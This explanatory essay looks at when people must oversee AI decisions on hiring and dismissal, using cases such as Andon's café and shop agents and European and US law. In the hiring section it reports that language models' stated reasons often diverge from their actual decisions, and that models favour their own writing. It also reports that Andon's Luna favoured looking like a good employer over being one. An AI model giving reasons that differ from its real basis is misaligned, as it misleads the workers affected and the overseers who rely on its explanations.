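A plan reaches its approver as a summary, and the summary leaves out the details that would reveal a mistake. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes a harmless example in which Andon's café agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. An owner checking the weekly budget would have seen a reasonable amount for groceries, but the baristas recognized the mistake because they worked in the kitchen.

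Staffing plans have the same weakness, and the results are worse. The hospital from the earlier example might have to cut one of four payroll clerks and ask an agent to choose which one.

| Clerk | Salary | Payslips last year | Months worked | Payslips per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $44,000 | 12,000 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Ben | $32,000 | 9,600 | 12 | 800 |
| Carla | $32,000 | 7,000 | 7 | 1,000 |
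| Dev | $30,000 | 9,900 | 12 | 825 |

If the hospital tells the agent to save as much money as possible, the agent picks Ana. If the hospital tells it to cut the least productive clerk and the agent counts payslips per year, the agent picks Carla, who spent five months on leave. If the agent counts payslips per month worked, Carla does as well as Ana, and the agent picks Ben.

The finance director sees the same line in all three plans, a cut in the payroll team from four posts to three. Each plan meets the target, and the director could approve any of them in good faith. Even with the names attached, the director might not know that Carla had been on leave, or that only Ana can run the pension system. The payroll manager would know both, so it matters a great deal who the hospital asks to approve the plan.

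### Choosing the objective

In the payroll example, the hospital's choice between yearly and monthly output determined who lost a job. The hospital made that choice, perhaps without noticing, before the agent produced anything to approve. A reviewer who later checks the plan for Carla will find the arithmetic correct. To reach a different result, the reviewer has to question the measure, which usually means asking for a new plan.

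Tangermann's *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers* describes documents obtained by The Verge, including a letter signed by an Amazon attorney. They show that a computer system tracked Amazon warehouse workers against productivity quotas and automatically fired hundreds who missed them, although it did not make every decision. Whoever set the quotas had already determined much of the outcome. A supervisor who checked only whether a worker had missed the quota would have approved the dismissal even if the quota was unreasonable.

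Amazon cannot calculate an error rate from the number of dismissals alone. It would first have to define a wrong dismissal. The rate could be close to zero if the definition covers only dismissals based on miscounted packages, but much higher if it includes workers who fell behind because of a broken scanner. An audit that compares dismissals with the quota would miss those cases.

A written objective is not enough either. Andon told Luna to make a profit, but the shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, which Andon attributes partly to lenient management. Much of the money may have gone on opening the shop, and Andon never expected a profit. Still, Luna paid above the market rate, agreed to higher pay when staff asked and approved leave that closed the store. Reflecting on the seven-day weeks, Luna wrote that it had been optimising for "feeling like a good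 employer rather than being one".

According to Andon's figures, reported by LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with employees in 63% of scenarios where their interests conflicted with those of the business, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business in 74%. Petersson expects this balance to shift because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. An employer that switches its agent to a newer model could therefore end up with stricter rotas and more dismissals, even if its handbook and written objective stay the same and no manager has approved a change in how it treats staff.

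## Why should a person make these decisions?

An employer may be content with a new model that dismisses more people than the old one, but anyone who objects has to explain what a person would add. Calls for a human in the loop often omit this explanation. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. The article lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking the blame, slowing things down and keeping a human employed.

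Four arguments matter most for having a person make decisions about jobs: a person may know facts that the system lacks, someone has to give reasons and answer for the result, people may be owed judgement by another human being, and separate managers do not all make the same mistake. A person who meets one of these needs may be useless for another. An HR lawyer can defend a dismissal at a hearing without knowing anything about the worker's job, while a team leader who knows the job well may have no authority to stop the dismissal.

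### Facts the system was not given

The hospital's agent undercounted the payroll clerk's experience because it did not connect "finance assistant" with her covering letter. *AI in human resource management*, an International Labour Organization working paper (Berg and Johnston, 2025), describes a similar case. A firm would have considered any qualified engineer, but its software excluded a graduate of a prestigious university because his engineering degree was a Bachelor of Arts instead of a Bachelor of Science.

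Berg and Johnston call this an easy problem to fix, and a current language model would probably not make the same mistake. Other facts, such as Ana's knowledge of the pension system, are not in any file, so on this argument the reviewer should be someone close to the work.

A person who can notice relevant facts can also be influenced by irrelevant ones, such as a foreign name. Kaya and Bogers summarise experiments in which recruiters rated otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's apparent sex or race. On one real recruitment platform, people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer messages from recruiters.

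Software may be less biased by names than people are. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names. Earlier studies did find such bias in other models, so an employer cannot assume its own tool is free of it. When the four models compared two CVs, their choice depended partly on which one came first.

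Managers can also make poor exceptions without being prejudiced. Roy and colleagues cite 2018 research that linked shorter employee tenure to managers overriding a hiring test's recommendations. But an exception can rest on a checkable fact ("this is an engineering degree") or on a good feeling about someone. An employer could require reviewers to name the fact the system missed, and check whether their exceptions favour one group.

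Automated decisions can do serious harm when nobody checks the facts. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the reviewers helped.

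### What is the tool measuring?

Sometimes the system has the right facts but measures the wrong thing. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada, a federal government body, piloted AI in its own hiring to find candidates with a "growth mindset", roughly the belief that people can improve their abilities through effort. Berg and Johnston used the supplier's patent documents to work out how the software scored this trait. It transcribed a recorded interview and gave a higher score the more often the candidate used words from a list, such as "growth", "development" and "learning".

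By this method, a candidate who says she loves learning and treats every day as a development opportunity could beat one who describes teaching himself to run the payroll when a colleague fell ill.

Some employers ask applicants to play games. In one, the player pumps air into a digital balloon for a reward, and the software infers the player's reaction time and appetite for risk. Berg and Johnston question whether these inferences match how a worker reacts in a real situation, or help predict who will stay in the job.

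According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, built models for each client using the results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. Such a model measures how much an applicant resembles people who already have the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this resemblance predicts good work, and the answer depends largely on which employees the client chose.

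Berg and Johnston concede that human interviewers also guess at future performance from a conversation, but argue that replacing them with software does not solve this problem. At one large multinational, a first AI pilot picked candidates whom the managers rated differently. The developers asked managers to write down why they accepted or rejected people, then retrained the system on those reasons. Development took two years, and the company eventually settled on a hybrid approach.

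As with the hospital's payroll cuts, checking each case would do little to correct a bad measure. The employer needs someone who knows the job to help choose the measure, and later to compare the scores with how the people it hired performed.

### Applications written by AI

Applicants use language models too, and this can distort scores in ways recruiters cannot see. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Even with controls for writing quality, major models showed a bias of 67–82% towards their own text. The bias is the gap between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one, so 82% means the model picked its own about 91 times in 100.

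In simulated hiring, applicants who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The models compared only the summaries, which probably exaggerates the effect.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators received only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also received the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points. One evaluator, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed essentially no preference for its own letters.

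In the worst pairing, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates still lost their place solely because of the writing tool they used. Letters written by small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so people without a paid subscription may be at a disadvantage.

Employers can reduce this bias without having a person read every letter, for instance by making sure the evaluator sees the CV or by choosing a less biased model. Xu and colleagues either told models to ignore a CV's origin or combined the votes of several models, which reduced the preference for AI text over human text by 17–63%.

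A human reader might not judge these letters much better. A study of the job site Freelancer.com, cited by Pagan and colleagues, found that widespread AI use made written applications so uninformative that employers hired highly able workers 19% less often.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Someone who loses a job needs to know why, if only to decide whether to contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues give firing as an example of a decision that needs this kind of justification. A language model can produce fluent reasons, but Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often diverged from their decisions. A worker could therefore disprove the stated reason without challenging the real basis for the decision.

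A manager who dislikes an employee can also look for a broken rule to cite, and may sincerely believe that the rule was the reason. Luna's logs were probably a fuller record than most managers keep. But other people know how to test a manager's account. They can question her, compare how she treated other staff who arrived late, and discipline her if she lied.

A human explanation can also make a bad decision look better than it is. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They suggest that adding a person could make a decision appear more legitimate whether or not the person's reasons are accurate. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight rules can also legitimise faulty tools without fixing them.

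The person who answers for a decision may be blamed for something they barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that later clogged, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

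A recruiter who has to approve 200 draft rejections before lunch has her name on every one, but other people chose the software, the cutoff and the size of her queue. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that failures in such arrangements are often outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat.

The person accountable for rejections should be able to change the AI tool's cutoff, add reviewers or switch the tool off. That person is more likely to be the head of recruitment than the recruiter working through the queue. How the law divides liability between employers and vendors is a separate question.

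### Judgement by someone who could lose a job

Even a correct decision with honest reasons may overlook emotional and moral considerations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve such considerations, and that algorithms cannot yet handle them and perhaps never will. They also argue that relying too much on what can be counted changes the decision. A manager deciding whether to dismiss someone might consider 20 years of service or a recent death in the family, even if the attendance policy mentions neither.

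According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe that anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy should also be subject to the laws they apply. Their argument does not depend on what AI can do. Extended to employment, it would favour a manager who can lose her own job and knows what that would mean over an AI agent, which has no job to lose in that sense.

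Employers are not courts, however, and many have never given applicants this kind of attention. The manager in the ICO's case study who only glanced at red-rated candidates hardly judged them as individuals. The legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several justifications for a right to a human decision by government and found none of them convincing. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that he instead proposes a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

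Huq's objection is convincing for the first screening of 600 applicants, most of whom have never met anyone at the company. The case for human judgement is much stronger for a dismissal, because the worker has a relationship with the employer and usually more to lose. Having a person sign off on the dismissal would not be enough. Andon Labs had a person tell its worker about the dismissal, which was probably kinder than an email from Luna, but such a conversation does little for the worker unless that person can still change the outcome.

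### The same rejection everywhere

Suppose someone applies to three employers that each reject 40% of applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance of being rejected by all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If all three use the same software with the same criteria, the chance is 40%, because the second and third decisions repeat the first. Researchers call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the result "outcome homogenization". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by Creel and Hellman that shutting people out like this is unfair even if the software is accurate overall.

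Bommasani and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often hiring models recommend an applicant for none of the positions they apply for. They obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. On average, the company's models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions were unrelated and made at the average rate, only about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same calculation.

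The study could not check whether some of these people were unsuitable for all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and the rejections looked independent of one another. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the experimenters had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on which applicants were worst. Human recruiters judging real applicants would probably agree more often.

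The exclusion was also only partial. The researchers tested 939 of the applicants against 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated people applying more widely than they really had, but not everywhere. These people needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

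Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones, though sharing changes which ten. They also suggest that a single algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect.

The pymetrics data support this last point. Overall, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants got a recommendation, close enough to pass the usual US test for discriminatory impact. But 10.6% of the individual positions the researchers could test failed it for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. This pattern would have been much harder to find if the 156 employers had relied on their managers' private impressions.

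Even if the number of jobs stays the same, the same people can be harmed repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this would happen, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. Pymetrics, however, let people take its tests only once every 330 days and reused the results in the meantime, so applicants who did badly could not improve their results until they were allowed to retake the tests.

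Hedden and Raghavan find a different criticism more convincing: that a shared algorithm wastes information. Raghavan helped develop this criticism in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), written with Jon Kleinberg. In their model, two firms hire one person each, and both can use a shared ranking that is more accurate than their own judgement. Each firm is better off using the ranking, whatever the other does. Yet the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgement, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistakes instead of assessing the candidates independently.

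A recruiter at each employer helps only if the recruiters sometimes disagree with the software. If ten recruiters each approve the same low score, the applicant still gets ten rejections. Using different tools would do more to prevent this. Creel proposes that individual firms add some randomness to their screening, so that a low score does not lead to the same result everywhere.

### What do applicants and workers think?

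The people affected do not always prefer a human. Among the studies Kaya and Bogers summarise, one found that employees considered AI systems for performance evaluation fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. In another, people recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, rated AI decisions on job applications as fairer than human ones. But a third found that applicants tended to see AI as less fair for CV screening.

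The findings may conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The phrase "the average human manager" might remind people of a bad boss. Paid participants assessing someone else's application also have little at stake, while real applicants have more to lose and may worry that software will miss what is unusual about them. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most.

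The Regulatory Review suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, could eventually call for AI to make them instead. Perceived fairness is also weak evidence of actual fairness, because applicants usually see only their own result and cannot tell how often the employer makes mistakes.

### What if the AI becomes more accurate than people?

If AI systems become clearly better than managers at predicting who will do a job well, there will be less reason to have a person check each case for missing facts, though a reviewer would still be useful for facts that nobody had recorded. People would still need reasons and accountability, because even a very accurate system makes some mistakes, and those it harms need someone who can correct them. The argument that people are entitled to be judged by another human being would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. Errors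 shared by employers that use the same system would become rarer, but each one could still affect the same person at several employers.

A right of appeal could meet several of these needs without requiring a person to approve every decision first. The rejected payroll clerk could supply the missing fact herself, and staff would review only the applicants who object. The hospital would have to tell her what the agent took into account and keep the job open long enough to reconsider her.

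Appeals can introduce new errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who successfully challenge low grades that their children deserved. Confident applicants might similarly appeal more often than others with better cases. Huq concludes that a review process should also examine how well the tool performs overall. This check is especially important when employers share an error, because an applicant wrongly rejected by ten employers who wins an appeal at one is still rejected by the other nine.

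An appeal against dismissal often comes too late. A worker who loses her job in November and wins her appeal in March may have gone four months without pay. She needs to be able to put her case to someone who can stop the dismissal before it takes effect.

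## What does European law reserve for human judgement?

European law entitles some workers to a human decision before they lose a job or an account, and others only to a review afterwards. In the European Union, the main rule comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The EU has since passed the AI Act and a directive on platform work, which is work found through an app, such as driving for Uber. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has recently loosened its rule on automated decisions.

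### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Rejecting an applicant ends no contract, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of a significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

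The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even when nobody invokes the "right" it describes, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* This particularly helps job applicants, since many never learn that software rejected them and so would never object.

An employer may still leave a significant decision to software if the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

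Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an applicant who thinks she will lose the job if she refuses hardly has a free choice. European regulators doubt that most consent given to an employer is valid. The contract exception is more promising. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, gave the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A company with 10,000 applications for 100 places, like the one in the ICO's study, could at least try this argument under EU law. The employer with 600 applicants would struggle to make it, because one recruiter spending five minutes on each CV could read them all in 50 hours.

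People also need to find out what the software did. Rijo describes a 2025 judgment (case C-203/22) in which the Court of Justice required companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim before the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. With such an explanation, the hospital's payroll clerk could spot the agent's mistake.

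### How much human involvement is enough?

Employers could easily escape Article 22 if any click by a person counted as human involvement, so the Working Party required meaningful involvement, "not a token review". Courts and regulators have since dealt with cases ranging from decisions made with no human to decisions where a person nearly always follows a score.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after finding that some of its decisions about drivers involved no human. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently blocked some drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together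 the EU's national regulators. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed. As Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The courts will have to decide whether permanent deactivations were automated. Uber's other two points seem more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether it broke the rule, because even a brief suspension stops a driver's income without warning.

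In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had dismissed several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. It argued that members of its risk team had reviewed the flags, and a lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to smaller decisions, such as deductions from drivers' earnings, so an automated decision can be significant even if nobody loses a job.

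The most far-reaching judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, which concerned scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since banks chose whether to lend. But a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the only decision-maker would have been the bank, which could not have explained the score as the agency could.

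The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If a recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores below 50, the score may count as the decision, even though she clicks "reject" each time. The court did not say how often someone must follow a score before they draw strongly on it. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because a careful recruiter would also often agree with an accurate tool. It would help to know whether she opened the applicants' files. One difference from hiring is that SCHUFA sold scores as its own business, while a hiring-software vendor often works on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer would normally remain responsible.

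Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has taken a similar approach to recruitment. A company planned to use an AI tool to analyse, score and rank CVs, and promised that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD responded with a formal warning that the person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion (Mondaq, *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*). The warning was preventive, and the AEPD did not find that the company had broken the law.

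More such cases are likely. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027, with a focus on tools that screen candidates. National regulators can decide whether to take part.

### Will the EU relax Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposal would rewrite it as a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed. It would keep the same three exceptions, but an employer could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

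That last change would matter most in hiring, where, in effect, more applicants would get human review after a rejection instead of before it. The employer with 600 applicants would no longer be barred from automating the decision just because a recruiter had time to read the CVs. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, and rejected applicants could still ask for human intervention.

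Article 22 has not changed so far. The EU has adopted the part of the package that amends the AI Act, but the GDPR part was still under negotiation in November 2026 (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026, *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*).

### What does the AI Act require?

The GDPR covers decisions about people, while the AI Act covers AI systems and divides the duties between the companies that develop them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Here the deployer is the employer.

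The Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" uses. At work, these include targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, making decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can seriously affect careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. Task allocation can affect livelihoods because an agent can cut a worker's income by giving her few shifts, without dismissing her.

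The Act bans some uses of AI even when a human reviews the output. Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec give the example of a video interview in which software scores a candidate's enthusiasm from their face. The ban on using AI to recognise emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design the software so that people can effectively oversee it. The person overseeing it must be able to:

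- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using the system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. They must also tell applicants if the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

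The AI Act does not require a person to approve each hiring or firing decision. Article 14 allows a recruiter to be in the loop, able to ignore the agent's draft, or on the loop, able to reverse a rejection after it has gone out. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act requires prior approval for one use, but it isn't dismissals. When a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

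Summaries of the EU AI Act can make its oversight duty sound stricter than it is. *Employment Spotlight*, from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists "human in the loop" among the duties for high-risk systems. An employer who takes the phrase to mean that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect will do more than Article 14 requires.

An employer can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose the hospital's agent sends its 212 rejections overnight, and the recruiter has the training and authority to stop the agent and reverse any rejection. That oversight could satisfy the AI Act. But nobody considered the applicants before the rejections went out, so the decisions were solely automated and the hospital would need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

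The duties for high-risk employment systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on human involvement in hiring and dismissals.

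### Does a human final decision change the risk class?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give little weight to many vendors' argument that their products are decision support and that a recruiter makes the final choice. The law firm Faegre Drinker summarises the Commission's approach as a functional test, under which a tool that meaningfully shapes access to jobs, for example by producing scores, rankings or shortlists, is covered even if a human makes the final decision.

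Adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, the guidelines point out that Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If adding a person changed the system's classification, an employer could escape the oversight duties by starting to comply with them.

Under the Act, a tool on the list can still fall outside the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns without replacing a person's assessment, or prepares for such an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for an exception. A tool that ranks applicants probably would not, because the exceptions never cover systems that profile people, which means using their data to evaluate traits such as performance or reliability.

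The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be legally binding. They do show how the two laws differ. If a recruiter genuinely decides each case, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to the decision, but the software she uses is still high-risk under the AI Act.

### Platform workers must get a human decision

The Platform Work Directive goes further than either law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Neither consent nor a contract creates an exception, and the rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

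The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and, if the worker asks, review it and reply within two weeks. The people who oversee its systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protects reviewers who may annoy their employer by repeatedly overruling the software, a problem that neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions.

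Under these rules, Uber's software could not suspend a driver for suspected fraud, even briefly, and leave a person to review the case later. Platforms will therefore need staff at night and at weekends, or will have to let some suspected fraud continue until staff return. The directive does not define how closely the person must examine a case, so courts may again have to decide whether a token review is enough.

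Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were far behind. In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to start only on 1 January 2027, a month late. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government was still drafting its law in May, with no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. Hungary had taken no steps, according to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*.

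The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. In a country that is late, a driver whose account is closed by software still has to rely on Article 22.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK, by contrast, loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Data protection law now allows an employer to let software alone reject an applicant or dismiss a worker, but the employer must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits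 remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A British employer that makes such a decision has not necessarily broken the law, but it must provide the safeguards. An EU employer may make one only under an exception.

The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, has proposed criteria for the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the person should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. They should do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases would never be checked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before the software decides anything about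 a particular person.

One of the regulator's examples resembles Luna's attendance policy. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. If an agent had issued the warning by itself under a handbook a manager had approved months earlier, that approval would not count.

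The draft also makes it hard for a person on the loop to count as meaningfully involved. If a manager has 24 hours to veto a rejection and never opens the file, the decision is solely automated, even though she could have stopped it. If she reads the file and lets the rejection stand, she is meaningfully involved. Employers will therefore need a record of what she looked at, and the ICO recommends keeping one.

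Human involvement takes place before a decision, while human intervention is a review that the person affected can request afterwards. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer must be able to change the result and should consider any new evidence. The employer has one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases, and might have filled the post by then.

These criteria may change. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code, and the Act lets the government define meaningful involvement by regulation. In October the regulator also asked for evidence about AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator mentioned human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging way to control agents, but did not make it a general requirement.

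### Which decisions need a person first?

The table covers only data protection law, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive. Employment law may require more. France, for example, requires a meeting with the employee before a dismissal, and the UK has separate rules on unfair dismissal.

| Decision made with AI | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or closing a platform worker's account | Human decision first, once national law applies the directive | Review on request |
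| Dismissing an employee | Human decision first, unless an Article 22 exception applies | Review on request |
| Rejecting an applicant | Human decision first, unless an Article 22 exception applies | Review on request |
| Sifting an exceptionally large number of applications | Review on request, if the contract exception applies | Review on request |
| Rejecting or dismissing someone using health or other sensitive data | Human decision first, with narrow exceptions | Human decision first, with narrow exceptions |
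| Allocating routine tasks by past performance, with no significant effect on the worker | Monitoring only, from 2 December 2027 | No specific duty |

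## What does American law require of employers?

No US federal law gives workers or applicants a general right to have a human make decisions about them. Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, provided the real reason is not illegal, such as race or age. Rules on AI decisions come mainly from states and cities. California will soon require a person to check some dismissals before they happen, while Colorado will let people ask for a human review afterwards.

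### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as the personnel file, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

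An automated decision system here means software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. The term could cover both an attendance tracker and an AI agent that recommends dismissals.

In Baum and Laux's terms, SB 947 puts a human in the loop for dismissals that rely primarily on software. But it does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to decide what happens when a manager gives an agent's recommendation and her own opinion equal weight. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it carried out the required review and gave notice. An employer in doubt is therefore safer if a person checks the case.

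The notice requirement may push employers the other way. An employer that primarily relied on a system has to tell the worker so in a separate written document, and few will want to tell a dismissed worker that software was the main basis for the decision. Some may respond by gathering independent evidence first, which would be a good result. Others may exaggerate the manager's role instead.

SB 947 does not cover hiring, so it gives Californian applicants rejected by software neither a review nor a notice. It also excludes gig workers, whom the EU's Platform Work Directive protects. A union can waive the law's requirements in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement does so explicitly and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination.

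### Could the hospital dismiss Carla?

Suppose the hospital with four payroll clerks is in California in the autumn of 2027. An agent finds that Carla processed 7,000 payslips in a year, while the four clerks averaged 9,625, and recommends dismissing her for poor performance.

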